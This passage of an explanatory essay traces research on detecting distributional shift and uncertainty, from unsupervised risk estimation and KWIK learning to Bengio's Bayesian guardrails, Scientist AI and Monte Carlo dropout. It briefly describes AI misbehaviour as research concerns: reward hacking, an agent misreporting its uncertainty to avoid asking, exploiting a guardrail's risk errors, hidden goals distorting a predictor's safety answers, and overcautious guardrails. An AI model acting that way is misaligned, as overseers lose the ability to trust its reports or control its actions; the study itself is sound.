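Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could write down a correct model of the data. Even if the candidates included every computer program, a finite amount of data would only allow learning among programs up to a certain length, and the one that describes nature might be longer. They were therefore interested in partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Their example was a linear relationship, $y = \langle w^*, x\rangle + v$, where the noise $v$ averages zero for every input but can otherwise have any distribution. These assumptions are enough to find $w^*$, which still minimises the squared error if the distribution of inputs changes. Econometricians had been developing such methods for decades.

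Unsupervised risk estimation applies the idea to a model's errors. It aims to estimate the error rate from unlabelled data, without trying to improve the predictions. If the new data are too unfamiliar for the model to predict well, the method only has to report a high error rate. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016), published in the same month as *Concrete Problems*, presented a method for this. It assumed that each input has three parts, or "views", which are independent of one another once the correct label is fixed. For a patient, these might be a scan, a blood test and a questionnaire, provided that a misleading scan did not make a misleading blood test more likely.

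The simplest case shows why agreement between views reveals accuracy. Suppose there are two equally common labels and three classifiers, one per view, and that classifier $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ whichever label is correct. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is $A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$. Writing $b_i = 2a_i - 1$ turns this into $2A_{ij}-1 = b_i b_j$, and the three rates of agreement then give

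$$b_1^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

If the pairs agree 74, 66 and 62 percent of the time, then $b_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $b_1$ is 0.8 and the first classifier is 90 percent accurate. The other two are 80 and 70 percent accurate. Two classifiers would give only one equation for two unknowns, and Steinhardt and Liang note that two views don't allow an exact answer in general either.

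The equation has another solution, $b_1 = -0.8$, in which the accuracies are 10, 20 and 30 percent. Steinhardt and Liang's method has the same ambiguity, because unlabelled images would not reveal whether the digits 0 and 1 had swapped meanings after training. The method returns the lowest error consistent with the data, which they call the "optimistic risk". Assuming the best case is an uncomfortable default for a safety check, although the result is correct as long as the model still matches the right labels better than the wrong ones on average.

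Statisticians had known since 1979 how to use agreement in this way for simple right-or-wrong errors. Steinhardt and Liang extended it to sequences and to penalties that depend on the model's probabilities, such as the logarithmic penalty used in training. The number of unlabelled examples their method needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes, but does not depend on the number of pixels. The new data do not have to resemble the training data.

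To test the method, they built images of handwritten digits by interleaving the pixels of three different pictures of the same digit, which guaranteed three independent views. They trained a classifier on 10,000 of these images, then changed the brightness of the test images by an amount that depended on distance from the centre. Using 10,000 unlabelled test images, the method estimated the classifier's error accurately across the range of distortions. They also used it to retrain the classifier without new labels. The retrained classifier did worse than the original under mild distortion, but under heavy distortion it nearly matched one trained on labelled distorted images.

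This shows that the calculation works when its assumption is true by construction. Real photographs rarely come in three independent parts, and Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They left open how much dependence between views the method could tolerate. The method also estimates average error over many inputs, so a hospital might learn that its classifier's error had risen to 20 percent but not which scans the classifier had misread.

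### Machine learning with contracts

Programmers can use a sorting routine without reading its code because it comes with a contract that it will return any list of numbers in order. Amodei and colleagues wanted machine-learning systems to have contracts too, a challenge that Steinhardt and Liang credit to a 2015 talk by Léon Bottou. The implicit contract of most learned models is that they work if the data they are used on have exactly the same distribution as the training data. Amodei and colleagues called this contract "extremely brittle" because the condition is rarely true and hard to check.

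A better contract would depend on a weaker condition. Steinhardt and Liang's theorem provides one such contract, because it guarantees an accurate estimate of the error whenever the three views are independent, however much the data have changed. Reachability analysis, a technique from control engineering, provides another. The system pursues its goal only in ways that let a known cautious policy return it to a safe region.

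A contract is less useful when its condition is hard to check, and dependence between views could also go unnoticed. Amodei and colleagues did not claim to have solved these problems, and asked whether partially specified models could ever handle complex applications or would only work in simple situations or make very conservative predictions.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also discusses a plainer engineering approach of training on many different distributions in the hope that the model will cope with a new one. One author had seen this work in speech recognition. In the paper's view, developers would still need to test such a model on very different data, and the model should still detect inputs too novel for a good prediction.

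### What to do after detection

The obvious response to an unreliable prediction is to ask a person, but Amodei and colleagues saw two difficulties. When the output has many parts, such as a transcript, it may not be clear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. Other researchers had begun to identify which parts of an output a model was unsure about, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, included the choice of questions in its agenda that year. Methods existed for switching to a conservative policy in urgent cases, but Amodei and colleagues knew of nobody who had combined them with a detector of unfamiliar inputs. A model can also abstain, and researchers developed rules for this over the next three years.

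"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explains the limits of asking people for help. A robot that checks every action with its owner is useless, so it has to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about. It also needs something safe to do while it waits for the answer.

A system that can act has further options, because it can reduce its own uncertainty. A robot that can't make out what someone is saying could move closer. It could also try a potentially dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled setting first, or practise listening to accented speech before having to rely on that skill. Amodei and colleagues thought that existing agents made little use of these options, perhaps because their training environments were too simple to require them. They described the question of how to respond as "mostly unexplored".

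As a demonstration, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed training a leading speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it would also be well calibrated on noisy and accented speech. It would not have to transcribe this speech accurately, but it should perform no worse on the original data. A more ambitious version would estimate its own performance, or bounds on it, across many tasks, including sentiment analysis and computer vision. The paper also suggested creating an environment in which an agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task and act on its estimate of its own transcription errors. Amodei said in the August interview that the group intended to follow up with papers on real systems.

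### Estimating accuracy without labels, 2022–2026

Estimating performance on new data, the larger version of that proposal, became a research field of its own. Garg and colleagues proposed a method that needs only one classifier. They use labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier gets 10 percent of familiar photographs wrong, they set the threshold so that 10 percent of those photographs fall below it. If 30 percent of new photographs then fall below the same threshold, the predicted error is 30 percent. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, the predictions were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for averaging the classifier's confidence after temperature scaling.

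The method did much worse when a known class included new kinds of members, such as dog breeds absent from the training data. On four such datasets, its average prediction error ranged from about 7 to 18 points. The other methods tested did even worse.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, went back to agreement between classifiers, but without assuming that their errors were independent. They relied on a regularity they had observed in hundreds of neural networks. On many benchmarks, a network's accuracy on new data is a linear function of its accuracy on familiar data, after both have passed through the function $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Whenever this is true, the agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line:

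$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar}) + b$$

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can fit $a$ and $b$ to the agreement rates and then use them to estimate accuracy. For a newly collected version of a standard image test, the fit gave $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. By this fit, a network with 90 percent accuracy on familiar images should get 81.4 percent on the new ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6 percent.

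On most benchmarks where the regularity held, the estimates were within about 2 points on average. It did not hold on cancer-tissue images and wildlife photographs, where the estimates were off by about 5 points. The agreement rates did not fall on a line in those cases either, so a user could have seen from unlabelled data that the estimate was unreliable. This improves on the covariate-shift assumption, which comes with no such warning. But the warning relies on an observed pattern, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes an attempt to break the link between agreement and accuracy by re-sorting images by how blue they are.

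*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) used such estimates to decide whether to use a model. Its test initially assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. It returns "suitable" if the unlabelled data give enough evidence against this assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise. On satellite images, it detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 percent. But the test's guarantee requires calibrated estimates of correctness on the new data, and Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about the shift. They recommend adjusting the margin and continuing to check.

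Another approach is to use an outside model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that a classifier's own outputs become biased when the data change, so they combine them with those of a model trained on a much broader collection of images. Across 18 test settings, their estimates of the classifier's performance were off by 6.53 points on average, slightly better than the 6.72 of the best earlier method. With a different outside model, the average error was 7.32 points, worse than the earlier method.

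Not knowing what kind of shift has occurred also remains a problem. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. In one simulation, customers became less active, which made them more likely to leave. In another, a database fault recorded zero activity for half of them, which made them look less active without making them more likely to leave. The paper compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and carries over the old labels. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of performance that runs from 0 to 1.

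| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost perfect when its assumption held, but it was worse than no correction when the database failed. When both changes happened together, both methods were worse than no correction. Amodei and colleagues had predicted this silent failure for methods based on covariate shift. Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the data pipeline itself, so that engineers learn about the fault from another source.

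Agreement between models has come back into use with language models, since it is easy to ask several of them the same question. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. Ranking the settings by agreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used disagreement to look for a model's individual confident errors, and found it more informative than the model's own uncertainty on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

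But models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several versions, such as reworded or translated ones. Sixty percent of the wrong answers were consistent across versions. Keeping only consistent answers usefully reduced the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 percent, but most of the errors remained. Comparing the two models did not solve the problem. Both were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 test items, whereas independent errors would have produced only about 45 shared mistakes of any kind.

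Steinhardt and Liang's independence assumption rules out shared mistakes. If three classifiers are each 80 percent accurate but always make the same mistakes, they agree every time, and the formula for $b_1$ gives their accuracy as 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample before trusting agreement in a new field. A hundred labelled examples drawn at random from the new data would be enough to estimate the speech recogniser's 22.5 percent error with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, without assuming anything about how the data had shifted.

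## Asking a person when plausible hypotheses disagree: the MIRI agenda of 2016 and its successors

In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, which lists eight research topics. The aim of the first, "inductive ambiguity identification", is for a system to detect cases in which its training data do not settle the right answer, and report them to people. If a system must not make even one serious mistake, people need a good estimate of its average error and also need to know which input it is about to get wrong.

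The name comes from a 2014 MIRI agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, who were concerned with teaching AI systems what people value. Human values are too complicated to write down, so a system would have to learn them from examples, and the examples won't cover every situation. The ambiguous label might then be "an outcome people would want" instead of "beagle".

Taylor and colleagues considered distributional shift, as presented that summer in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, very similar to their own problem, with the same underlying technical challenge. The main difference was that they included cases where the training data are insufficient to specify the right goal, which *Concrete Problems* treated under a separate heading. They also set a higher standard, wanting guarantees that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period.

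### The tank parable

Their example was a story from a 1992 article by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in which the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network worked so well with so little data that the researchers became suspicious. They found that all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to measure brightness.

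This probably never happened, and Taylor and colleagues called it a parable. But Dietterich told them a similar story from his own laboratory, where a classifier had learned to identify bugs on microscope slides from the size of the bubbles in the slides. The laboratory had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days.

In both stories, two rules fit the training data perfectly, so the data can't show which one the user wants. A good classifier would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask a person for the label. A Bayesian classifier could do this if one of its variables represented how much the light matters, but choosing the right variables is hard. Active learning, in which a model requests labels for the most informative examples, could also help. One labelled photograph of an American tank in sunshine would rule out the brightness rule.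 But most guarantees for active learning assume either a very simple set of rules or new inputs that resemble the old ones. Using the system could itself change the inputs. Taylor and colleagues imagined the Soviets disguising their tanks once they heard about the classifier.

### Why 95 percent was not enough

Conformal prediction, which Dietterich's team had tried, is another way for a classifier to report ambiguity. In a common version, the developers set aside 99 labelled photographs and score each one by how badly the model did on it, for example as one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The 95th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new photograph, the method returns every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

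The guarantee assumes that the new photograph and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new photograph's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls in the first 95 places 95 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct label.

Taylor and colleagues objected that exchangeability is only slightly weaker than the usual assumption that all examples come independently from one distribution, so a cloudy day full of Soviet tanks would violate it. They also considered 95 percent too low when a single error may be disastrous. If a system makes 100 independent decisions at that level, the chance that all 100 sets contain the right label is only 0.6 percent. Raising the level to 99.9 percent increases the chance to 90 percent, but over 1,000 decisions it drops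 to 37 percent. The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so the failures could all occur in the rare cases that matter most.

### Knows what it knows

They were more interested in a framework from reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what it observes next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) named the framework KWIK, after the initials of the title. A KWIK learner may return the symbol ⊥, for "I don't know", instead of an answer, and it then finds out the correct output. One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The probability of a failed run must stay below a chosen $\delta$, and the number of times the learner returns ⊥ must stay within a limit fixed in advance.

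The simplest general method, the enumeration algorithm, starts with a finite set $H$ of hypotheses, each of which assigns an output to every possible input. When an input arrives, the learner computes the output of every hypothesis still in the set. If the outputs are all the same, it returns that output. If any two differ, it returns ⊥, a person supplies the correct output, and the learner deletes every hypothesis that gave a different one.

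Suppose that in the army's photographs, the Soviet tanks all stand in sunshine in front of a forest, and the American tanks all stand under cloud on open ground. Three hypotheses fit these photographs: the label depends on the type of tank, on the brightness, or on whether there is a forest. The user cares about the type of tank.

| New photograph | Type rule | Brightness rule | Forest rule | Result |
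|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tank, sun, open ground | American | Soviet | American | ⊥; the person answers "American", which deletes the brightness rule |
| American tank, cloud, open ground | American | deleted | American | "American" |
| Soviet tank, cloud, open ground | Soviet | deleted | American | ⊥; the person answers "Soviet", which deletes the forest rule |

Only the type rule is left, so the learner never needs to ask again. It started with three hypotheses and asked two questions. In general, it needs at most $|H|-1$ questions. It asks only when at least two hypotheses disagree, and they can't both match the person's answer, so each question eliminates at least one. The true hypothesis always matches the answer, so it is never eliminated. After at most $|H|-1$ eliminations, it is the only one left, and no further disagreement is possible.

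This argument requires no assumption about where the inputs come from, so the guarantee isn't weakened by distributional shift, or even by an adversary choosing the inputs. The disguised tanks wouldn't weaken it either, as long as the true rule still applied to them.

Knowing something about the form of the answer can also greatly reduce the number of questions needed. In an example from Li, Littman and Walsh, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who only memorised outcomes might have to ask about every one. But there are only 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm needs at most 89 questions.

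### What the guarantee costs

The most serious condition is that one of the hypotheses must be right. Suppose the user wants to know whose side a tank is on, and an American crew captures a Soviet tank. The set never included a hypothesis about the crew, and the type rule is the only one left, so the learner answers "Soviet" without asking. It sees the correct output only after returning ⊥, so it won't find out about the mistake.

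Taylor and colleagues also pointed out that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables. A neural network has far too many possible weight settings for the limit of $|H|-1$ questions to be useful. Noise increases the number of questions. To learn the bias of a coin to within 5 percentage points, with a 5 percent chance of failure, the algorithm of Li, Littman and Walsh has to return ⊥ 738 times.

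Some rules that are easy to learn by making mistakes are very hard to learn without them. Suppose a machine is safe only if certain of its 40 switches are on. A learner that guesses "unsafe" whenever it is unsure will make at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need to ask something like $2^{20}$ questions (about a million) because it isn't allowed to guess.

In 2011, Szita and Szepesvári had tried to relax the requirement that one hypothesis be correct. Their "agnostic" version of KWIK handles some cases where no hypothesis is correct, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules. Taylor and colleagues wrote that an ideal system would detect when the world contained patterns that none of its hypotheses could model well, but they left open how to build one.

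### Pessimism and a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that asks a mentor for help while acting to collect rewards. It can act before all its hypotheses agree. It gives each possible model of the world a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, perhaps 95 percent, and picks the policy with the best worst case across those models. The larger the mentor's expected advantage over this policy, the more often the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It always does so when this policy's worst-case value is zero.

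Cohen and Hutter assumed that the true environment was among the agent's models and the mentor's policy among its models of the mentor. They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before, provided that a program can recognise $E$ within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes the first occurrence of $E$ itself is at least

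$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true model $\mu$.

The proof relies on a second model, $\mu_E$, which matches the true model $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the probability of $\mu_E$ remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the probability of $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ among the models it considers. The worst-case reward for causing $E$ is then zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers, even if its designers never thought of $E$.

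The theorem can require a very high $\beta$. If the true model starts with a probability of 1 percent and $c_E$ is one tenth, a 99 percent guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 99.999 percent. The theorem also treats good and bad events alike, so an agent this cautious would avoid being the first to cure a disease as readily as it would avoid being the first to cause a disaster. Deferring to the mentor also doesn't prevent a catastrophe that the mentor might cause.

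The main objection is that nobody can run this agent except with very simple sets of models. To make it plausible that the set includes the true model, Cohen and Hutter suggested one that covers essentially every computable environment, but updating probabilities over such a set is intractable. They acknowledged this and hoped that practical approximations would keep some of the guarantees.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

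Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoided Bayesian inference for this reason. They consider an agent that, for each input it receives, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through round $t$ without a catastrophe, so the chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product $\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$. Most learning theory only requires the average error to shrink, which is too weak when one error can be a catastrophe.

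They assume "local generalization" instead of a set of world-models. This means that if the mentor's action was right for one input $x'$, then using it for another input $x$ is worse than the right action for $x$ by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, a constant times the distance between the two inputs. A surgical robot that has seen how to handle one patient can treat a very similar patient in the same way at little extra risk.

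Plaut and colleagues proved that any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. The agent asks about only a few sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and over enough rounds a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

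The guarantee therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are tolerable. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm, but before taking an action, it asks the mentor for help if the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. It also occasionally asks at random. As the number of rounds grows, both the rate of asking and the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe go to zero.

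They may go to zero very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each input, the bound on the gap shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the bound on the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, after a million rounds with $n=1$ the gap is at most 0.01 and the agent asks at most 100,000 questions. With $n=10$ the limits are 0.52 and 720,000, so the agent could ask in most rounds and still be guaranteed little. An agent might do much better than these worst cases, but the bounds weaken as $n$ grows, and describing a photograph takes far more than ten numbers.

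The approach also depends on measuring familiarity correctly. Plaut concedes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the algorithm needs perfect distances between situations, which is unrealistic. He also reports an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to an expert for the rest of the level, and compared ways of deciding when to do so. Two established detectors of unfamiliar inputs, one of them based on disagreement within an ensemble of models, did no better than handing over levels at random. The two best methods were to ask for help whenever the agent's top probability was low, and to ask with a fixed probability at every step. The second method mostly catches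 agents that have been playing for a long time without success, and it worked only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

Plaut suspects that the change in the coin's position was too subtle for detectors designed for stranger inputs. This is a problem for the plan, since the tank parable also involves a subtle difference. He also accepts that an agent with bad goals might misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking. He therefore proposes using the method during training, with an agent that is unsure of its objective and so has a reason to ask.

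Plaut describes later work in which he and his co-authors extended the guarantee to agents whose actions permanently change their environment. Liaw and Plaut (2026) removed the need for a mentor. Their agent can always abstain safely, and it explores outwards from familiar situations, on the assumption that risks don't rise suddenly.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Cohen also worked with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio on a guardrail, a separate system that blocks another agent's dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority. Listening to whichever member predicts the most harm is always safe, but that member's theory may be very implausible.

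Suppose there are three theories, and the data so far give them these probabilities:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Harm it predicts from the action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The average prediction is the sum of the products, 0.102. A guardrail that blocks actions above 0.2 would allow this one, even though theory C may be right. Bengio and colleagues' first bound uses the theory with the largest product, which is C, so the risk estimate is 0.9 and the guardrail blocks the action. They proved that after enough data this estimate is never below the true risk, if the examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

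The second bound drops that condition, so it can hold under distributional shift. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose share of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it is at least $\alpha$. The bound is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the guardrail drops theory C, whose share is 0.1, and the bound is 0.02. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it keeps C, and the bound is 0.9. The bound holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true theory. If that probability was 1 percent and $\delta$ is 5 percent, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005, so even a very unlikely theory can lead the guardrail to block an action.

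The theorem again requires the true theory to be among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails where this was so, on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too high. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first, so a 5 percent failure rate requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. The theorem held at values this close to zero, but the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to one, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction.

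Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first among the open problems. They also ask how to compute the probabilities for realistic theories, and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

### Scientist AI

The next year, the guardrail became part of a larger proposal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed building "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Considering many theories is meant to prevent overconfidence. The system could help scientists with research, including on how to build more capable AI safely, and it could check the actions of other AI agents.

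*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the predicting part. Developers would convert its training text into records such as "this author claimed X", and the system would estimate separately whether X is true. This should stop it from imitating what people say. It gives no prediction if the predicted risk of harm from answering is too far above the risk from abstaining.

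The main assumption is about training, which must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. To cause a large disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that few predictors would do this by chance, and that such training has no reason to favour them. They proved that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

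$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply such a share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. But nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small, and the safety case depends more on those reasons than on the multiplication.

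Critics doubt that a powerful predictor would remain free of goals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that a strong generator of hypotheses would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that the equivalent of goals could then arise wherever its model of the world was wrong, even without a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can predict its own effects even if nothing in its training pushes it to choose them. They concede that a goal-directed process could still form inside the network and give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They think such a process would either be visible in those explanations or require coordinated errors of a kind that their theorem makes improbable. Bengio also told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people had underestimated how compatible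 the design was with agency, partly because of how he had presented it.

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. It measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the training data, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether those data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. If they don't, even a perfect predictor would let a harmful action through without a warning, as the KWIK learner did when it confidently mislabelled the captured tank.

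## Bayesian deep learning presents itself as safety research, 2015–2017

Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees, which were available only for small sets of hypotheses. Gal and Ghahramani had proposed a method that offered no guarantee but worked on ordinary neural networks. On their 2015 poster, they promised uncertainty estimates "without changing a thing" and printed five lines of Python code to produce them. They suggested that developers could use the estimates to diagnose a model's weaknesses, or to run a fast, simple model on most data and a specialised one on the rest. For critical systems, they advised developers to "pass data to a human to decide".

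The poster doesn't mention AI safety. The full paper, *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), gave two examples of systems that might pass uncertain inputs to a person: a post office machine that sorts letters by zip code, and a system responsible for critical infrastructure in a nuclear power plant.

### A wider definition of AI safety

By October 2016, Gal was using the term. In *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), a blog post about the doctoral thesis he had just submitted under that title, he put a discussion of AI safety first in his list of new material. It is section 1.3 of the thesis, "Model uncertainty and AI safety", in the opening chapter, *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*. (The online version cites an accident report from 2017, so Gal must have revised the text later.)

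Gal began with situations where people hand control to an automated system and a mistake could threaten lives. He included medical recommendations, drones and self-driving cars, high-frequency trading and the control of critical systems, and placed them all under "the umbrella field of AI safety". He acknowledged that other AI safety researchers mostly concentrated on reinforcement learning, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for its discussion of reward hacking. He would instead discuss supervised models, which learn from labelled examples and do harm by giving the wrong output.

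Gal's definition put more emphasis on preventing a classifier's mistakes from hurting people, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also has a section on distributional shift, with a medical classifier and a power grid among its examples. An uncertainty score is an obvious remedy for harmful classifier mistakes. But an agent that has found a way to cheat its reward function may be certain about everything it does, and an uncertainty score would not expose it. Under Gal's definition, people who had never worked on reward hacking could describe their research as safety research.

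Engineers can use formal verification to check that a rule-based trading program works as intended before they switch it on, but Gal thought this impossible for a learned model. He therefore proposed treating the model's uncertain outputs as special cases, which a person or a slower, more elaborate model would handle. He said only that in some situations this "might be key" to preventing unintended behaviour.

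Gal's 2017 slides, *Bayesian Deep Learning*, promoted uncertainty as useful for safety, but also for interpretability and small datasets. They listed "Easily fooled (AI safety)" among the problems of deep learning. The experiments in the slides are about small datasets. A network that used its uncertainty to choose which handwritten digits people should label reached 5 percent error after 335 images, while one that chose at random needed 835.

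### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was already a standard training technique. Whenever the network processes a training example, the software switches off a random selection of its units, which discourages it from memorising the examples. Developers normally stop the switching once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani left it on. They ran the network $T$ times on the same input, with a new random selection each time, and averaged the results:

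$$\bar p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y\mid x,\hat\theta_t)$$

$\hat\theta_t$ stands for the weights left active on pass $t$. The method is called Monte Carlo dropout because of this random sampling. Ten passes were enough for a reasonable estimate. Each pass uses a slightly different network, so the passes can stand in for the many plausible settings of the weights in the earlier entropy formula. The average entropy of the passes estimates the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between them (the mutual information) estimates the epistemic part.

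Suppose a model tells dogs from cats, and two passes give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each pass has an entropy of only 0.325, so the remaining 0.37 comes from disagreement between the passes. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5), the total is still 0.69, but none of it comes from disagreement.

In one demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani took 12 progressively rotated images of a handwritten 1 and ran each through a trained network 100 times. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For images in the middle, the output for a single digit varied between passes across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. They wrote that one would expect the model to ask a person to label such images.

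They also trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them predict a value far beyond the data. With ordinary dropout, the network gave a senseless value with high confidence. With the switching left on, the average prediction was still wrong, but it had a wide band of uncertainty around it. This network used ReLU units. With tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, the band stopped widening. In *Deep Insights*, a later chapter of the thesis, Gal noted that the uncertainty depends heavily on the type of unit and on the assumptions made before training, both of which the designer chooses.

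Other researchers had already averaged predictions over random passes, but Gal and Ghahramani gave a Bayesian justification for reading the spread of those predictions as uncertainty. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights and updates it on the data to get a posterior, which gives the plausibility of every possible setting of the weights. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so variational inference uses a simpler distribution $q$, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani chose a $q$ that randomly sets columns of the weight matrices to zero, as dropout does. They showed that finding the closest $q$ of this kind amounts to ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights, so anyone who had trained a network this way had already carried out approximate Bayesian inference.

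The approximation can be poor and underestimate uncertainty, which is worse for a safety check than overestimating it. In the chapter *Uncertainty Quality*, Gal used a network to fill gaps in a record of the sun's brightness, and the network's uncertainty inside the gaps was considerably too small. He warned that all variational methods underestimate uncertainty unless the true posterior has the assumed form.

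### Deep ensembles

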